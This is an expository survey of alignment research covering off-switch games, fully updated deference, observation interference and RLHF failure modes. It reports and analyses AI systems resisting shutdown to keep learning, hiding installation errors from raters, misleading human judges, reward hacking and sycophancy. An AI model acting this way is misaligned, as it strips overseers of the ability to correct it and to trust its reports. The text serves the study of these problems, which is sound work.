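*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which some robots have a sign error in their reward formula. A safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$ instead. Since this is always 2 or 54, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it has learned about $\theta$. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50. Even if everything goes well in the other 95%, the human's expected payoff is about −1.

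Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more reward from continuing. Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey the command. The human can now order the safe action and then shutdown, for an expected reward of 0.9. However, the faulty robot will avoid the states where the command works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too, so nobody benefits. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward. If the robot could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it would avoid the button.

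Another safeguard is to have the robot obey for a trial period and check how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey points out that this check can also fail. If the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name, it will predict the human's orders perfectly but may then carry out the bad action every time.

The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot has the correct belief about the human's reward. Carey chose numbers that make the loss large, so they don't show how common such errors would be, but the logical point does not depend on them. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, yet in the off-switch game the robot's willingness to be switched off depends on the rest of the system being right. Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that shuts the system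 down even if the reward function or prior contains serious errors. The system would also need an incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a system could feasibly be described within the same framework.

### Fully updated deference

Even an agent that starts out uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. In his example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that humans know which. When it begins to pursue the first, its programmers move towards the shutdown button, so it concludes that the first is wrong and that two remain.

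Suppose pursuing the right function would be worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a compromise 5. If the AI shuts down, the humans will achieve 6 by themselves, since they are less capable but know what they are aiming for. Shutting down therefore beats guessing or compromising. But the AI could also resist shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursue it, which would be worth nearly 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

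The AI defers to humans only because it expects their behaviour to track the correct reward function, and it can learn from any behaviour that does. If the designer made it believe that it couldn't learn the function from people, it would therefore have no reason to defer to them. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve makes no difference, because the AI then acts on the weighted average of the remaining functions, as if that average were a single fixed goal.

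Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of the off-switch game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself an action to which the off-switch argument applies. If the humans might object, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, it should announce its plan and let them decide. If it is certain that observing is harmless, the humans have nothing to object to. Russell also thought that Yudkowsky's conclusion required a badly chosen prior,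 one that gives zero probability to all but a few terrible goals. An AI with a broad prior would move gradually towards the truth and act cautiously on the way.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He argued that under any learning rule anyone knows how to write down, its best estimate at that point would be far from what people value. Russell also replied that even a prior that excludes the exact truth might do little harm. If the AI ends up with a goal whose pursuit gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without it. This follows because the example assumes a small loss, but Yudkowsky's worry is about errors that become much larger when an AI optimises for them.

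*Astral Codex Ten* concluded that the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Russell's first reply doesn't settle this, because the off-switch argument requires the AI to treat an objection as evidence. An AI that assigns zero probability to people's real preferences may treat an objection as a mistake, like the fully confident assistant in the table. Carey's faulty robot is a small proof that this can happen. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also favours Yudkowsky, since more data will not fix a wrong assumption about how people's values and errors combine. But if the prior includes the right answer and the evidence picks it out, an AI that keeps working may be doing what people would want. Yudkowsky's argument then gives no reason to expect a bad outcome, though it still shows that uncertainty alone will not keep an AI open to correction.

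On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool and said that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because present methods cannot track the necessary kinds of uncertainty.

### Correcting a robot in one round

A robot may also be impossible to correct in the short term simply because it reads people too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. One possible design, which I'll call wide, needs both new blocks at the side. The tall design needs one at the side and one on top.

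 The person knows which design they want, and the robot has only a prior belief.

A literal robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide design will put the next block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to put it at the side or on top, since both are correct. If the robot gives the wide design a prior probability $b$ and sees a block at the side, its belief rises to

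$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, this remains below one half. The robot then puts a block on top and completes the tall design. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes the tall design. A person who wants the wide design has no move that will get it, and assuming that people are more rational does not help.

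The remedy is a robot that expects the person to teach it. It reasons that a person who wanted the tall design would have put the block on top, which would have been clearer and no harder. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide design, however unlikely that design seemed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies in games they call action-separable, where every goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by using them. The calculation takes about as long as planning with the goal already known.

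The proof concerns the limit of perfect rationality, and the robot needs a person who understands the convention. If someone wants the tall design but places a block at the side without thinking about the robot, it will add another at the side and spoil the design. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns about this sensitivity, but reply that their robot still responds more to what people do than a literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell had described the general tension on AXRP. An agreed code can convey almost anything about a person's goals, but the robot may do arbitrarily badly if the two sides understand the code differently. Imitating ordinary behaviour conveys less but is more robust.

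"Corrigible" also has a narrow meaning in this result, namely that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, whatever the robot's prior belief. This does not help if a goal is missing from the list or a formula has the wrong sign, which are the cases that worry Carey and Yudkowsky.

### When an aligned assistant hides information

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) lets each player see only part of it and asks whether an assistant that shares the user's reward would ever obscure the user's view.

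By their definition, an action interferes with observations if the assistant has another action that would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative signal. One signal is strictly more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling part of the first, but not the reverse.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, it installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. The best assistant turns logging on so that the user sees any failure, whereas the assistant of Lang and colleagues earned better ratings by hiding the error. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has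 no information the human lacks and the human plays optimally.

They found three reasons why it might.

- **The assistant knows something it cannot say.** A user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other programs but has no way to tell the user. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. With an unlimited and costless channel to the user, it would not need to.
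- **The assistant wants to learn a preference.** A user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant needs to know, for later jobs, whether the user prefers machines built around graphics chips. If it makes one of the computers look like such a machine, the user's choice will reveal the answer. The need disappears if the two can talk freely, or if the user is willing to signal the preference through an otherwise unrelated choice.
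- **The user makes mistakes.** One of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 points, and the other is worth 0. A full manual page gives the exact values, and a short summary says only which setting is better. With the Boltzmann formula and $\beta = 1$, a user who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns about 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual earns about 3.86, because the choice between 1 and 0 is easier to get wrong.

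The CUDA example seems to conflict with the principle that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of the individual action, which does hide information. If the user knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions and nothing else, they can infer from the short list which versions will work, which they could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues also prove that every such game has some optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere by this standard.

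The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists. In the example with two computers, the pair would require the user to choose a computer according to a private code instead of picking the better one. If the user makes Boltzmann errors, then in some games every optimal assistant interferes even at the level of whole policies. The user must also know the assistant's policy to benefit from it. A travel assistant that removes flights it knows to be cancelled can show the same short list as one that removes comfortable flights to make its job easier.

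Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among products whose value is the sum of two numbers, one visible to the human and one that the assistant may know. Hiding a product steers the human away from it but also stops the human from seeing the number that was visible to them. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere. Since this assistant shares the human's reward exactly, a designer who catches a system hiding something cannot conclude from that alone that its goals are wrong.

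### Learning to help over many rounds

These results describe optimal play but not how a human and an assistant would arrive at it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees their current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

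They compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. For a fraction $\alpha$, the assistance regret is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, their methods keep this regret from growing faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. If the best fixed pair would average 0.9 per round, the learners eventually average at least about 0.57. If the two players start with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

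The problem is hard because there are so many joint policies. Ten possible preferences and five actions for each player already give $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and the human chooses the action whose response suits their current preference. A new response helps less when the list already contains good ones. The method exploits these diminishing returns, since efficient algorithms for problems of this kind can guarantee 63% of the best value.

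No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, and most specialists think they are not. This limit applies even to a single planner who controls both players, so it doesn't come from manipulation or mistrust. The positive result also requires a lot of the human, who has to run a prescribed algorithm and change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

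Preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. This assumption covers a user who wants beaches in summer and museums in winter, but not one who comes to like night trains because the assistant keeps booking them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove in an appendix that learning optimal assistance has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. They model this case as an adversary who picks each new preference after seeing what has happened, so the result does not rule out good assistance for someone whose tastes shift more mildly or regularly.

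The regret formula is also harder to interpret when preferences respond to the assistant's actions. It scores every alternative policy on the preferences that actually arose, although a different policy would have produced different ones. If the assistant books night trains for a year and the person comes to love them, the formula scores a policy of booking flights using the preferences of someone who loves night trains, rather than those the person would have had if the assistant had booked flights.

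## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less of people than an assistance game does, since they only have to compare finished outputs. A reward model learns to predict those comparisons, and the policy, here a language model, learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose the travel assistant answers a request $x$ with two itineraries, $y$ and $y'$. Designers usually assume that a rater prefers $y$ with probability

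$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. If raters choose one itinerary over the other 88% of the time, the two rewards differ by 2. The reward model is a neural network $r_\theta$, and its training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

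where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If raters see everything and follow the formula, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every possible run up to an added constant. Lang and colleagues note that this is enough to determine the best policy.

The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around one stable preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might push many raters' judgments in the same direction. The reward model would then fit the shifted average, and collecting more ratings would not correct the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no measurements yet.

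The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty, with weight $c$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model was trained. The policy that maximises the whole expression has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study what training does to a model's habits:

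$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/c}.$$

In this idealised solution, training makes high-scoring responses more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but the trained policy can only write responses that the starting policy could also have written.

### Where the policy affects the evidence

The policy can influence the comparisons in several ways:

- It writes the responses that people compare, so it determines which comparisons are available.
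- If it acts on a computer, its actions can determine how much of its work the raters see.
- Its wording can change what raters believe about a response and, over longer contact, what they want.
- If designers collect new comparisons after training, the trained policy writes the next set of responses.

In a single round, the starting policy writes every response the raters judge before optimisation begins, so the same raters can produce different reward models depending on the starting policy. The learning process is formally riggable if sampling counts as the agent's action, but the policy gains nothing during sampling by influencing the reward model.

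Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = c \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) writes the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities plus a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so DPO can put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy still learns from comparisons of responses that the earlier policy wrote, so it also learns any distortion in how raters judged them.

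| Method | Who writes the compared responses | Can the trained policy affect later comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| One round with a reward model | The starting policy | No |
| Repeated rounds | The starting policy, then the trained versions | Yes |
| DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | Usually the starting policy | No, unless designers collect more |

Whether this influence changes the target or only the evidence about it depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave, for instance as a representative sample of the public. A policy that misleads raters in either of the first two roles corrupts the evidence but leaves the target unchanged. If the raters have authority,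 their verdict is the target, so a policy that sways them changes the target.

### Raters who see only part of the work

When the assistant hid its installation errors, its rater could not see the whole run. Lang and colleagues define the resulting failures by comparing two quantities. The true return, $G$, is the total reward a run deserves. The apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average of the returns the rater thinks possible after seeing the log. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as $G$.

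For any run, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

A policy's average true return is $J$, and its average apparent return is $J_{\text{obs}}$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower $J$ than the reference policy. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

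Lang and colleagues prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, and RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that, averaged over a policy's runs,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-.$$

A policy that does worse in truth but looks better must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both.

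In one worked example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA. It gains 10 points if that installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. If the assistant suppresses the error messages and the installation fails, it loses another point because the user dislikes hidden failures. The log then looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

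Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The rater values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so the rater prefers the silent log. If the installation instead works one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, the silent log is worth −4.4 and the rater prefers the visible failure.

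| Policy | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The honest policy would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. In the second case, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks to the rater as if it is hiding a failure. RLHF therefore selects a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. Because suspicion causes the problem in the second case, making raters more suspicious is not a general remedy.

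Designers could do better if they knew what raters believe after seeing each log, because they could then look for a reward function that explains the ratings given those beliefs. Even with unlimited ratings, however, they could learn only the average value of two outcomes that look alike. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. A reward function could overvalue success with messages suppressed, undervalue ordinary success by a balancing amount, and still predict the same ratings, and an assistant trained on it would still hide errors.

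Lang and colleagues describe what remains unknown as

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ maps the returns of possible runs to the rater's average for each log, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ maps rewards for individual states to returns for whole runs. The expression describes every change in returns that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero for the rater after every log. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant.

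This happens in a second example, where the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records nothing when an installation succeeds, so the log looks the same whether the assistant installed NumPy successfully or never tried. But other runs show the value of stopping without trying, and the value of an unrecorded success can then be calculated from the rater's average for that log.

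In four simulated tests across the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, since the ratings left a dangerous ambiguity. They also prove that without such ambiguity, small enough mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return function. The method is hard to use because beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Designers could instead combine a few expensive, fully informed ratings with many cheap ones, or let raters question the system about what happened.

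### Models that became more convincing

Even a rater who can see everything may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would teach models to exploit raters' lack of time. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and to argue for each answer, and trained another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to write programs.

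The experiments with questions used two reward models. One learned from general preferences between chatbot responses, and the other from people's evaluations of answers and arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The judges could consult the passage or run their own tests, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and earned more for correct decisions. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They measured the false positive rate, which is how often judges accepted a wrong output, only on questions that both versions got wrong.

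| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points for the first row. After training, the question-answering model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code whose errors were harder to find. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test. The judges spent slightly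 longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The study became a standard example of RLHF teaching models to mislead, but later work casts doubt on how far it applies. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored answers without access to the passage, so they could not check arguments against it. The policy usually received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut short.

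Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the other changes but again gave the policy only part of the passage and the reward model none of it, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning may therefore account for part of the difference between the two experiments.

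Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retest the other two rows of the table. The original measurements remain evidence that optimising a reward computed without the information needed to check the truth can produce outputs that fool people who have that information, but they are weak evidence about an RLHF system whose policy and reward model both have the information they need. Wen, the original study's first author, defended the missing passage by saying that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other sources of information.

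Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems trained on users' own feedback have acted on it. One example is the flattering GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' clicks. They think it is less clear how often training on paid annotators' judgments has the same effect. However, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs.

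*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language rather than wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) also became more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark. This supports the idea that responses can become more satisfying while becoming less candid, though a rise in such language does not by itself show that people believed more falsehoods.

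### When quality and bias come together

Raters can also reinforce something they do not want when they judge every response correctly. Suppose a response has two features. Let $q = 1$ if it is helpful and 0 if it is not, and let $b = 1$ if it promotes a particular airline and 0 if it does not. A simple reward model adds them with weights:

$$r = w_q q + w_b b.$$

If every helpful response promotes the airline and no unhelpful one does, raters can only compare responses with $q = b = 1$ to responses with $q = b = 0$. The difference in reward is $w_q + w_b$. If raters choose the helpful response 88% of the time, the weights must add up to 2, but the comparisons don't determine how that total is divided between $w_q$ and $w_b$.

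| Weights that fit the comparisons | Helpful, promotes airline | Helpful, no promotion | Unhelpful, promotes airline | Unhelpful, no promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_q = 2$, $w_b = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_q = 1$, $w_b = 1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $w_q = 0$, $w_b = 2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

More comparisons of the same kind would improve the estimate of the sum but would not separate its parts. To separate them, a rater would have to compare two equally helpful responses, only one of which promotes the airline, but this policy never produces such a pair.

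In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy with a strong but imperfect correlation of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, on responses written by another model. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the training responses were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI". The other half were unhelpful or harmful and did not use the word. They then sampled four responses from the policy to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair.

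In 41.21% of the pairs GPT-4.1 ranked, the chosen response contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true of only 0.12%. Twenty people who judged a total of 1,000 prompts showed the same pattern, at 36.05% and 1.31%. When two responses had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the keyword itself. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

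Before RLHF, 19.4% of the policy's responses to the test prompts contained "AI". After training with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), all of them did. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, raised the rate from 20% with one sample to 60% with sixteen. It also amplified nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a desire for self-preservation.

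Hahm and colleagues deliberately gave the starting policy this correlation, so the experiment shows that a policy's own samples can carry a bias through RLHF, but not that ordinary training produces policies that do this. They say that whether the correlation arises naturally is an open question. Without the trigger phrase, a policy with the same correlation on all prompts still went from 45.4% to 97.2% with sixteen samples. The increase depended on the difference in quality. When responses with the keyword were only slightly better, the rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when the two kinds were about equally good, it did not rise.

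Despite the name "alignment tampering", the policy never altered a rating or the code that calculates reward. The mechanism also does not require the model to recognize that it is in training.

Three reward-modelling methods meant to resist reward hacking did not prevent it. InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant features, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training examples meant to separate relevant signals from irrelevant ones. With WARM, the keyword still spread to every response. With InfoRM and RRM, it peaked at 59% and 67% of responses, but their policies also improved less. They beat the starting policy in 64% and 70% of comparisons, compared with over 90% for the WARM policy.

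Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by looking for two clusters of responses, one with higher rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one. However, it had a false positive rate of 56% when used to identify prompts that contained the trigger.

### Frozen and updated reward models

If designers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, the policy cannot make its target easier, because the same reward function scores whatever it writes afterwards. But freezing may not end all of the policy's influence.

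But a frozen reward model retains whatever it learned from earlier samples. To separate this effect from the policy's own habits, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from their altered policy, then used them to train two ordinary models in which quality was not linked to the keyword. The rate of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases were much smaller than in the altered policy, but they show that biased comparisons can affect a policy that did not write them. In a further test with best-of-$N$ sampling, an otherwise ordinary data set with 5% biased comparisons amplified the bias about as much as the original comparisons did.

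A frozen reward model can also amplify a habit that it does not favour. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models, trained on other data, that preferred responses without the keyword "AI" when content was similar. Best-of-$N$ sampling with these models still made the keyword more common, because the altered policy's good responses usually contained it, so selecting for quality also selected for the keyword. This corresponds to the first row of the table in the airline example, where the reward model has learned the right weights but every helpful response available to it promotes the airline.

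Shapira and colleagues give the general condition. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not. For a fixed reward function, the idealised training solution changes the frequency of the trait by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/c}\big),$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/c}$ under the starting policy. The trait becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high value of $e^{r/c}$ among the starting policy's responses. It makes no difference whether the reward function values the trait itself or something that accompanies it.

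Suppose 20% of an assistant's replies flatter the user and score 2, while the rest score 1. With $c = 1$, training raises the share of flattering replies to 40%. With a weaker penalty, $c = 1/3$, it rises to 83%. If only 1% of replies had been flattering before training, the share with $c = 1$ would be below 3% afterwards. The exponential also weights the highest scores heavily, so under strong optimisation a trait can spread even if it lowers the average score, as long as a few replies with it score extremely well.

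Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, learned reward functions often gave agreement a higher score than correction, and the direction of this gap predicted how behaviour would change. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing, and it keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. The method requires designers to know which trait they want to suppress and be able to recognise it in a response.

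Updating the reward model allows people to correct it, but it also lets the trained policy generate the new evidence. The usual objective does not reward the policy for its effect on the next reward model, but the keyword spread through the altered policy even without that reward.

Hahm and colleagues tested updating the reward model over five rounds. After each round, they collected comparisons of the best trained policy's responses to 2,560 new prompts and added them to the old comparisons. They then trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the original policy. The keyword "AI" spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then the trained policies were using it in almost every response, so most of the new comparisons were between two responses that both contained it, and these did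 not train the reward model to favour it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the original policy's better responses were still mostly those that contained "AI".

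## When people's preferences change under the system's influence

Reward models, assistance games and the other methods covered so far mostly assume that the user has a fixed preference, which the evidence may reflect accurately or inaccurately. If a person's preferences change, the designer also has to decide which of them the system should serve.

### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues model this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

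$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

$S$ contains the possible states of the world, $A$ the system's actions, and $\Theta$ the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and mood, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change how the person evaluates later events. In the original assistance game, $\theta$ never changes.

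The reward function a person has in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone with healthy habits may have firm views about what an assistant should do if those habits lapse. The model therefore leaves open what the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

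They measure influence against a baseline in which the system always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the do-nothing policy and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This is a wider notion of incentive than the one in causal influence diagrams, because it includes side effects.

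### Scoring each step by the person's current preferences

In one example, a recommender can show a user, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values a step with conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a step with it at 100 and a step without it at −100.

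Suppose Bob's cognitive state at the start of each step determines the reward for that step. The first push then gives a reward of −100, and every later push gives 100.

| Horizon | Total if the system never pushes | Total if it always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

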